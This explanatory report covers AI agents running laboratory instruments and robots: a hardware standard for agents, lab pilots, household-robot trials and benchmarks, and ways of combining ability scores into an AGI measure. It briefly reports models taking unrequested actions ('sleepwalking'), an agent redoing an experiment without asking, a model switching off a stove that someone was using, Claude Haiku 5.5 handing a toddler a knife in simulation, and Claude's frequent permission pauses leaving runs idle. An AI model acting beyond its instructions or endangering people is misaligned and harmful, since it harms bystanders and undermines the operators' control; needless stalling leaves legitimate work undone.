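6. The sensor reading. A thermometer measures 35.2°C, and the driver returns this number to the model as text.
7. The next decision. The model waits and takes another reading, or reports a fault if the temperature has stopped rising.

The heater's own thermostat switches the current on and off, so the model only has to choose the target.

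An AI model can control a robot arm in the same way. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes a software toolkit in which an agent reads an arm's camera and joint positions and decides the next movement. Developers can try their code on a simulated arm and switch to the real one by changing a single setting.

Language models have run chemistry equipment since 2023. *AutoLabs* recounts how, in that year's Coscientist system, GPT-4 broke a chemical goal into steps, looked up the hardware's instructions, and sent commands to a remote laboratory and to liquid handlers, machines that measure out and move small amounts of liquid. Another team later connected GPT-5 to a remote laboratory for six rounds of experiments on making proteins outside living cells. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *La Agente Óptima* that such demonstrations depended on software tailored to particular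 tasks and machines.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Without a shared standard, engineers have to write separate software for each combination of agent and instrument. *LAP* (2026), which proposes such a standard, gives the example of ten agents that each have to work with 40 instruments. Engineers would need 400 connections without the standard but only 50 with it, one for each agent and one for each instrument.

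Anthropic developed its Model Hardware Standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened a research preview in August 2026. The standard gives every device a driver with two basic commands. "Read" gets a value from the device, such as its temperature, and "write" changes one. Each device broadcasts its presence on the network in a standard format so an agent can find it.

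An agent needs more information than a list of commands to use an unfamiliar device. For example, it may need the weight of a robot arm, which people often look up in a paper manual or remember. Users add such facts to the driver as tags in ordinary language, which they write themselves or provide by answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent relies on this file, so a wrong weight or a missing limit could lead it to send a harmful command.

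The safety limits include bounds on each setting, emergency stops, and interlocks, which block an action unless a condition is met, such as a door being closed. They work at the hardware interface and don't depend on the model's judgement. If the heater's upper bound is 60°C, a request for 90°C fails. But a request for 50°C goes through, even if it would ruin a sample that has to stay at 37°C.

An agent can send commands by three routes:

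- the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets AI models use outside tools
- the command line, where the agent types instructions as text
- code files, which are programs that can combine many commands to several devices

Any company's model can use the standard. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it wants to avoid "vendor lock-in for scientists".

Laboratories already had standards for connecting instruments, including SiLA 2, which dates from 2018. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the standard's launch and first results, the new standard adds a device description written for an AI model, including physical constraints and safety limits. Two days after the launch, noze found no public text of the standard, so outsiders could not yet check how strictly it enforces those limits.

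### Why agents write scripts

A model that reasons about every step is often too slow. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), four models from 2024 operated a microscope with average response times of 7 to 17 seconds. Models have improved since then, but *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) still lists the delay between commands as a limitation, caused by slow reasoning and slow internet connections.

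To get around the delay, an agent can write a script, a fixed program that sends commands without running the model each time. In Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and tried again. It then used what it had learned to write a script that could align the laser with a single command.

Scripts are also useful for long, slow jobs. A model that monitored a chemical reactor for five days would spend most of that time, and a lot of money, processing unchanged readings. A script can monitor the reactor and call the model only when something needs a decision. It also repeats a task the same way each time, and an engineer can read it before running it.

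The disadvantage of a script is that it can handle only situations its author planned for. An agent that writes one has to either find out in advance most of what could go wrong or be available when something unexpected happens.

### Laser recovery at QuEra

Anthropic gave the standard to a small number of laboratories and manufacturers before the launch, and several of them published results. Anthropic and these partners chose the cases, so the results show what is possible but not how often such projects succeed. Anthropic also sells Claude, the model they used.

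The most detailed results come from QuEra, which builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms. If vibration or a change in temperature knocks a laser off its frequency, the computer stops. A laser can also look stable at the wrong frequency, so anyone restoring it has to check the frequency against an independent reference. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to do this.

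QuEra's specialists had already written a recovery script by hand. According to noze, it worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra says the script took two to three weeks to write, while noze says several months.

Claude then worked on the problem with a real laser on a test rig worth about $700,000. One copy of Claude proposed an improvement, a second wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser and a fourth studied the results. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight. The old script always followed the same steps, but Claude's version reads the instruments first and chooses its steps based on the readings. If the frequency has barely moved, for example, it adjusts only one or two controls.

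QuEra tested the finished script on seven kinds of fault, with 100 trials of each. The script restored the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%, usually within six seconds and in the hardest cases within about 14. QuEra traced all five failures to the same problem with the test rig, and the script correctly reported each one. The success rate was much higher than the old script's 58%, but the old script may have faced a different mix of faults.

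The laser also slipped 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the system recovered it every time. These cases are valuable because nobody chose them, but there are so few that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

The script ran without AI, so the 99.3% success rate applies to a program Claude wrote, not to Claude's own decisions as faults occurred. The pilot is better evidence that a model can learn to run an unfamiliar machine by experimenting on it, then write a working program based on what it learned.

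Claude did stay in control for a second task, tuning 12 settings that affect how steadily the laser holds its frequency. Before the tuning, the laser lost its frequency about 1.6 times an hour. Afterwards it ran for about 19 hours without losing it, when the old rate would have produced about 30 losses. noze reports that the error Claude was trying to reduce fell to about a tenth of what a specialist's settings had produced.

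QuEra then compared Claude's settings with a specialist's fresh attempt, using an instrument Claude had not had access to. The two were equally good across most of the range, but the specialist had missed one source of noise that Claude's settings almost eliminated. This comparison is more informative than the tenfold improvement, because an optimizer can improve the measure it optimizes without improving actual performance as much.

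Claude also needed help. It couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware, and a laser engineer stepped in more than once when it was about to pursue a plausible but wrong idea. Claude often stopped to ask permission before a slightly risky step, so some experiments sat idle all night. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent that wasn't cautious enough.

### Dilutions at Carnegie Mellon and foam at Genentech

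Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to run dose-response experiments, which measure how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. An agent coordinated a liquid handler, a robot arm, cameras and a plate reader, which measures many small samples on one plastic plate. The equipment ran on three computers with incompatible software. The experiments ran about three times faster than before.

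Connecting the equipment took about eight hours, whereas a manufacturer would usually need several weeks. The plate reader had only on-screen controls and no programmable interface, but the researchers wrote a driver for it. Software can therefore sometimes operate equipment without official access.

In one run, the highest concentration was too strong for the plate reader to give useful results. The agent rejected the data, halved the top concentration and repeated the experiment on a new plate without asking anyone. The researchers also deliberately created six problems, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. In each case, the system blocked the command before anything moved. This is encouraging, though noze notes that six is a small sample.

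The biotechnology company Genentech used the standard to automate a common test for the amount of protein in a sample. Claude had to find how fast the liquid handler should draw up and release water and a thicker protein solution. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, and Genentech's experts found both speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

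Foam caused more trouble, because thick liquids form bubbles when a machine moves them, and the bubbles upset the measurements. Claude treated the errors as software problems and tried again in the same small well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Genentech's researchers had to explain that the fault was physical, and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved it as instructions for future experiments.

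Safety limits would not have prevented this mistake, because each attempt was an ordinary command within the permitted range. To avoid it, Claude needed to know how the liquid would behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that experts must still supervise its physical reasoning. At Tetsuwan Scientific, which automates biology laboratories, however, a camera detected bubbles in a tube, and the system suggested spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge.

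So far there is much less evidence about factories than about laboratories, where all the pilots with published results took place. Manufacturers have joined the preview, and Doosan Robotics is testing the standard's use in quality checks with robot arms.

### Choosing the experiment

Running a laboratory involves choosing experiments, operating instruments, and loading, cleaning and repairing them. An AI could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

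Automated laboratories often choose experiments by Bayesian optimization. A statistical model predicts the result of each untried set of conditions and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The laboratory then tests conditions that look promising or whose results would greatly improve the model's predictions, and updates the model with the results.

Möller and colleagues, mainly at the universities of Toronto and Amsterdam, built an agent called Óptima that sets up and supervises this process. The agent writes a program for the whole series of experiments and steps in only when something needs interpretation. In 23 experiments over five days, it raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59%. The series used much less starting material than one directed by people, and cost less despite high bills for running the AI model. The study is independent of Anthropic, but the researchers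 were testing their own system.

In a second series, Óptima tried to make a liquid whose droplets would have a contact angle, the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface, of between 64° and 66°. It detected and corrected a measurement failure partway through and reduced the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°. It then showed the kind of judgement a scientist needs by concluding that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommending that they be changed.

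Models do less well when they choose experiments without a statistical method. Möller and colleagues describe a search for a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction. An agent needed about one hour of reasoning for 160 experiments, while the human experts spent 34.7 hours. But the agent tried a narrow range of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, and the experts found a catalyst that was more active on average.

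They also cite a test in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the experimental results before showing them to AI agents. The agents performed about as well as before, which suggests that they were relying on what they had learned in training rather than on the new data. Adding a separate statistical step for choosing experiments fixed the problem.

### Operating the instruments

The pilots and Óptima show that agents can operate several kinds of instruments, but they don't give an overall success rate across many tasks. Mandal and colleagues tried to measure one by writing 100 tasks for an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it, and having the models carry them out on a real instrument. Some tasks only required looking up information, while others required taking an image and analysing it.

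GPT-4o did best, with a success rate of 65%. About three quarters of its errors came from faulty code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outperformed other models on written questions about materials science but did considerably worse than GPT-4o at operating the microscope. Models also sometimes took actions nobody had asked for, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking".

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced all four. The comparison between written questions and laboratory work still gives a reason to test a model on the equipment itself before calling it competent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that mistakes in the laboratory can also damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

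More recent work restricts what the agent may do. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an agent choose measurements and interpret the data within limits set by people, but required authorization for any operation that would change the state of the laboratory. The agent ranked a set of oxidants (chemicals that take electrons from other substances) in the same order as a conventional program. Chemists confirmed that the agent had correctly interpreted the data and identified failed experiments.

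Successful automated laboratories existed before language models could run them, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) attributes much of their autonomy to reliable scheduling software, well-calibrated instruments and specialized error handling. A language model makes the equipment easier to direct and can plan new combinations of steps, but it would accomplish little with a badly calibrated instrument.

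### Loading, cleaning and repair

The evidence is weakest for work people do by hand. Robot arms carried plates between instruments in several of the pilots, but this is closer to equipment control than to manual skill, because the plates come in standard sizes and the instruments stay in known places.

People still prepare the equipment. Before Óptima could start its chemical reactions, a technician had to confirm that the right vials were in the right positions. If someone had swapped two vials, the software could have sent every command correctly and still mixed the wrong chemicals.

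The pilots also didn't test whether an AI could clean a blocked tube, replace a worn part or restock a laboratory for a month. QuEra's script can restore a laser in seconds, but someone with tools still has to replace the laser when it breaks.

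## How well do robots handle unfamiliar manual tasks?

Robots can fold towels, pick goods in a warehouse and work an espresso machine, but they fail much more often in places they haven't seen before. In a 2026 test in 30 unfamiliar homes, humanoid robots completed 56% of their attempts at three household chores. Laboratory robots mostly avoid this problem because their surroundings stay the same.

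Three proposed tests of general intelligence depend on manual skill. One requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's home, another to assemble flat-pack furniture, and the third to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

### The coffee test

Steve Wozniak told a Brazilian technology magazine that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee", according to Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007). Assembly Magazine reports that he later challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup. The fullest version of this test is in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account of a workshop on measuring progress towards AGI.

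The robot starts outside the front door of a typical home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot must then:

- knock or ring the bell, explain why it has come, and go in when invited
- find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment
- make coffee to the householder's taste
- serve it in another room

The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

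Making coffee is much easier for a robot when the machine, the mug and the counter are always the same, because engineers can train it on that exact arrangement. In a stranger's kitchen, the coffee might be in a tin or a sealed bag, and the machine might need a paper filter. The Foresight Institute's account allows the robot a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but argues that nobody could program the movements for every combination of machine, container and worktop. It suggests that a ten-year-old who had practised for a week in various homes could probably pass in the vast majority of others.

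In January 2024, the robotics company Figure showed its Figure 01 humanoid operating a Keurig coffee machine, a task it had learned from videos. A Keurig brews from a sealed pod, so the robot did not have to measure coffee or fit a filter.

ELLMER, a 2025 study from the University of Edinburgh, came closer to the test. A robot arm followed spoken instructions, examined its surroundings and made coffee, adjusting its actions when something unexpected got in the way. But because the robot was only an arm, it couldn't come to the front door, look for the kitchen or carry a cup to another room.

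*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that operates an espresso machine about as well as models trained specifically for that job. An espresso machine takes more skill to use than a Keurig, but the result doesn't show that the robot could use whatever machine the householder owns, and none of these demonstrations covers the whole test.

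### The furniture test

In the flat-pack furniture test, an AI sees the parts and instructions for a piece of furniture and has to assemble it using a robot. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus includes a similar task with a model car.

IkeaBot, a system built at MIT, assembled IKEA's Lack table in ten minutes in 2013. Several robots worked together without human help and computed the order of assembly from the shapes of the parts. This arguably passes a loose version of the test. But a Lack table has only a top and four legs, so a system that can assemble one might be unable to build a wardrobe.

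Rivière and Denain (2026) set a stricter version of the furniture-assembly test in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI. The furniture must be about as complex as a dressing table, and the robot must not have trained on that model of furniture. The robot may take up to four times as long as an average person, and the result must be sturdy enough for normal use.

In February 2026 they judged that robots were still at an early research stage on this task. The closest demonstration they found was a robot in Berkeley that held planks in position while a person put in all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles.

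Fastening screws may now be less of an obstacle, at least in simulation. *PyRUA-REAL* (November 2026) tested programs that controlled a simulated robot on layouts the researchers had kept hidden. After a round of improvement, the success rate on this task rose from 9% to 82%. The programs still inserted a key only 18% of the time and never managed to put away a laptop and headphones.

### The employment test

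The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005, and the AGI Society lists it among its tests for AGI. To pass, AI systems must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's Charter sets a higher standard for each job, but only for "most" economically valuable work.

Robots already do some physical tasks well enough for businesses to use them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots pick and move items with more than 99% reliability. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the quality standard.

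A job usually includes more than one task, and some robots do much of the work but still need people for the rest. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Amazon's Vulcan robot calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

Cost is another obstacle. Anthropic built an index of how well robots can do the tasks in American jobs, which it summarizes alongside Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*. Anthropic found that robots can do three quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of them. Nilsson's test doesn't mention cost, so a robot could pass it and still be too expensive to employ.

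### How robot models produce movement

Many of the most capable robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

At each step, the model receives the latest images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". It then predicts a short series of movement commands. The robot carries out some of them, the cameras take new images, and the model predicts again, so it can respond if the door sticks or a towel slips.

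Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model has about five billion parameters. Most of them interpret images and language, while a smaller part produces movements quickly enough for the robot to use. A separate component breaks a large job, such as cleaning a kitchen, into steps. Another generates a picture of how the scene should look a moment later. The picture can show details that are hard to put into words, such as how to grip a handle.

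Ai and colleagues also trained the model on failed attempts, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. These labels let the model learn from poor attempts while still allowing an operator to ask for a fast, high-quality performance. In one test, the model folded a T-shirt with a type of robot that had never been trained to fold laundry. It did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at controlling the same robot remotely. People first coached the model through loading a sweet potato into an unfamiliar air fryer, and the developers then used that coaching as training data so it could do the task alone.

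Other models use more kinds of sensor data. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that also receives images from palm cameras and signals from fingertip touch sensors, and that controls every joint from the robot's legs to its fingers.

### How language models control robots

A language model can also write scripts for a robot, as it does for laboratory equipment, without being trained to produce movements from thousands of recorded demonstrations. But it is hard to write explicit rules for handling something like a crumpled towel, which has a different shape every time.

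*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of robot control. A walking robot needs about 83 commands a second, but language models could produce fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model chose its next command.

Models that directly controlled a simulated arm completed only 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks. Part of the difficulty was judging position. When the researchers added a cursor that showed what it was pointing at and how far away that object was, the strongest model's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

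The language models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action (VLA) model, accepting or changing its proposed movements. But on familiar tasks, every combination did worse than the VLA model alone, because the language models sometimes changed good movements. Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that the VLA model couldn't do alone, where some of the newer language models succeeded in some attempts.

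General-purpose models have since improved. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has beaten leading vision-language-action models at handling objects. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Astra completed 76 of 182 manipulation tasks (42%), and Anthropic's Fable completed 45. Nine of Fable's results were missing and counted as failures.

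The same study shows that a model can understand a task and still fail at the physical part. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had to make a robot sit on a target. In seven of eight attempts, it found the target, came within 20 centimetres of it and gave the command to sit, but the robot never sat down successfully.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment on how much a language model helps beginners program a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

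The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers, get data from the robot's camera and lidar, and write a program for steering the robot to the ball. Finally, they had to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude still had no connection by lunchtime. The organizers eventually gave that team a hint, and the gap would probably have been larger otherwise. Once connected to the camera, however, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster.

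Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. The robot programmed with Claude's help could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. It also struggled at first to see the green ball on green artificial grass, because the team had trained it to look for green.

With only two teams, differences in skill could explain some of the result. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the team without it more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

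Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, this time with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. These are the times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed:

| Who did the tasks | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
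| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but without enough control. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch the ball, so the hardware was good enough.

The model was about 19 times faster than beginners who had help from an older Claude, but this is weak evidence of how it compares with a robotics engineer. The tasks it completed were mostly equipment control, because the robot could already walk and the model only had to connect to it, read its sensors and direct its movement. Bringing back a rolling ball requires something closer to manual skill, since each push has to correct for the last one.

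### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence considers adapting to new places and objects harder than dexterity. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) explains that even a simple cleaning job changes from one home to the next because the objects and their positions differ.

In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered, and had them tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, which for the living room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial failed, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

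In a blind evaluation, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Figure had pretrained the model on a large collection of human behaviour. A version without that pretraining succeeded only 9% of the time, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

This is strong evidence that pretraining helps, because Figure kept the rest of the training and the test the same. The strict scoring also makes the 56% more informative than a video of one success. But Figure ran the test itself, and the robots had already trained on these three chores in other places. The test measured how well they could repeat known chores in new homes, not whether they could learn new ones. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model does not generalize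 at all.

A success rate of 56% is also far below what a household would need. If the robot succeeded at each chore 56% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish all three on only about 18% of visits. Most adults could do all three almost every time. Rivière and Denain found that robots took two to ten times as long as people on most household tasks, but speed matters less than reliability because a robot can work while its owner is out.

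Several benchmarks from late 2026 measure how much performance drops in unfamiliar conditions, though they use simulated robots. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Gemma, an open model from Google, on 174 combinations of homes and tasks in ten new homes. Gemma passed 73, or 42%. At the rates it achieved on the same tasks in the benchmark's main house, it would have passed 105, or 60%. Gemma did nothing prohibited in the main house, but in seven of the eight new homes with a cooking task, it switched off the stove while someone was using it.

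*X2Real* (2026) found a similar drop when it tested four robot models on tabletop tasks. All four did worse in unfamiliar conditions, and one fell from 54% to 34%. The benchmark also gives credit for partly finished tasks. DreamZero completed only about 5% of tasks even in familiar conditions but had a progress score of 34, so it often did part of a task correctly before failing.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested whether robot models could use common sense when handling objects, without training on the benchmark's tasks. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success rates across these benchmarks aren't directly comparable because the tasks and robots differ, but in both comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar settings, the rate was roughly a third lower in the unfamiliar ones.

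Companies have also begun to put robots into people's homes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that a first batch of 100 household robots has entered testing. In a model apartment in Wuhan, one of them served bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company pursuing humanoid robots for home cleaning. Such trials could eventually provide better evidence than a benchmark if the companies publish how often the robots fail and how often they need human help.

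### Why physical tests are hard to run

In a video, an autonomous robot can look exactly like one controlled remotely by a person. Rivière and Denain point out that 1X's Neo robot has been shown watering plants, but apparently not autonomously. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for over six months, but acknowledged that people had to take control in many unusual situations. A fair test would record every time a person intervenes, including remotely.

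Companies can also choose which attempts to show. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one success is enough for a video. Rivière and Denain note that most demonstrations are short and heavily edited, and some are sped up by up to tenfold. They give more weight to an hour of unedited footage in which a Figure robot sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%.

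Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether AI models could fly a drone to find and follow a person in an office. They split the job into five parts and compared the models with software that a team of people and AI had written. In ten simulated runs, Fable 5 matched that software at least once on four of the parts, but its average result was good enough on only three. When it flew the real drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway.

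To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at a task at least 99% of the time, a team would need to run 299 trials in a row without a failure. At ten minutes per trial, including reset time, that is about 50 hours for one task. For the coffee test, each trial should also be in a different home, so the team would need access to 299 homes.

Simulation makes repetition much easier. The Toyota Research Institute, for example, compared robot models in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. But a simulation contains only the difficulties that its designers thought to include. When Berman and colleagues asked a language model to walk a real robot to a table, the model steered it toward the table's reflection in a glass door, and someone had to stop the robot before it hit the glass.

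Written tests are cheaper still, but they can mislead us about how a model will behave when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models the same everyday situations as written questions and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave safe answers in writing. But when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower.

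## Can performance on many tasks be reduced to one measure?

Giving an AI system a single score for general ability requires choosing which tasks to test and how much each one counts. Suppose a system completes 90% of office tasks and 10% of household chores. It scores 90% on a test of only office tasks, 50% on an even mix, and 30% if there are three chores for every office task.

Choosing which tasks to include overlaps with choosing how to weight them. Leaving out a kind of task gives it no weight, and adding many similar tasks gives that kind more weight. A test with 80 coding problems and 20 problems of other kinds mostly measures coding, even if every problem is worth one point.

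### Weighting tasks by simplicity

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure that does this. It defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, including a person, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards.

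In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes its guess.

The measure adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer program could describe:

Score = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

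*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which is never more than 1. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

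Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A simple program that repeated whichever action had earned the most reward so far would score higher, because it would do slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

The formula doesn't exclude physical work, since an agent's observations could be camera images and its actions motor commands. But describing a realistic kitchen would take a far longer program than describing a coin game. If the program were 1,000 bits longer, the kitchen would have 2^1000 times less weight, so being able to cook there would add almost nothing to a robot's score.

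### Why nobody can calculate the score

*K*, like the H in Chollet's formula, measures algorithmic complexity, so it is not computable. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

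*K* also depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language, and a language designed for board games could describe chess very briefly. This example shows how much the choice can matter for two agents in two environments:

| Agent | Performance in environment 1 | Performance in environment 2 | Score if *K* is 2 and 4 | Score if *K* is 4 and 2 |
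|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2625 | 0.1125 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2125 | 0.2875 |

If *K* is 2 for the first environment and 4 for the second, their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. Agent A scores 1.0 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.2625 and beats agent B. On a machine that swaps the two values of *K*, agent B wins easily, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine would make little difference. One machine can run another's programs using a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the translator's length. That is a small change for a very long program, but an environment's weight halves with each bit added to its shortest program, so a 100-bit translator could change the weight by a factor of up to 2^100.

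In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious the problem is. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward for ever and another brings none. They then construct a measure that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that happens to choose the right first action scores more than 0.999, and one that chooses the wrong action scores less than 0.001, whatever else either agent can do.

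Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right reference machine. Another choice of machine gives a score near zero to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the standard.

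*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify giving simpler ones more weight. Even if simplicity is a good guide to which explanation is true, it doesn't follow that simple tasks matter most. People care more, for example, about whether an AI can run a hospital than whether it can win a coin game.

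### Averages, geometric means and minimums

Practical tests use a short list of abilities instead. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 these scores out of 10 on the ten mental abilities in their definition of AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
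| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is the average of the ability scores, expressed as a percentage. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to "prioritize breadth", but high scores in some abilities can still offset a low score in any other. For example, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its zero for memory storage.

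A geometric mean, which here is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, lets high scores compensate for low ones less than an arithmetic mean does. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but a single zero makes the whole mean zero. The minimum allows no compensation because it uses only the lowest score. GPT-5 scores zero on both measures.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for stricter rules than the average because mental abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 3 for memory storage and otherwise matches it. The table shows that system's rating under each rule, before and after we add an eleventh, physical ability scored at zero.

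| Rule | GPT-5 | With memory storage at 3 | With memory storage at 3 and a physical ability at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% | 55% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The modest improvement in memory raises the average by only three points but changes the other two results much more. Adding a physical ability then reduces the score to zero under the stricter rules.

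The best rule for combining scores depends on how people will use the system. If they can give it only the tasks it does well, strengths in one area make up for weaknesses in another, and an average is reasonable. If it has to do a whole job alone, one missing ability can cause it to fail. For example, an assistant that writes perfect letters but can't remember clients from one day to the next can't manage their accounts.

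Combining scores with a geometric mean or a minimum can be too strict. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would have scored zero for auditory and visual processing, and therefore zero for general intelligence under either rule.

The results also depend heavily on how we divide the abilities. The test scores long-term storage and retrieval separately, but the theory of human intelligence behind it treats them as one broad ability. If we merged them and gave GPT-5 the average of its two scores, its overall average would rise from 57% to 61%, and its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

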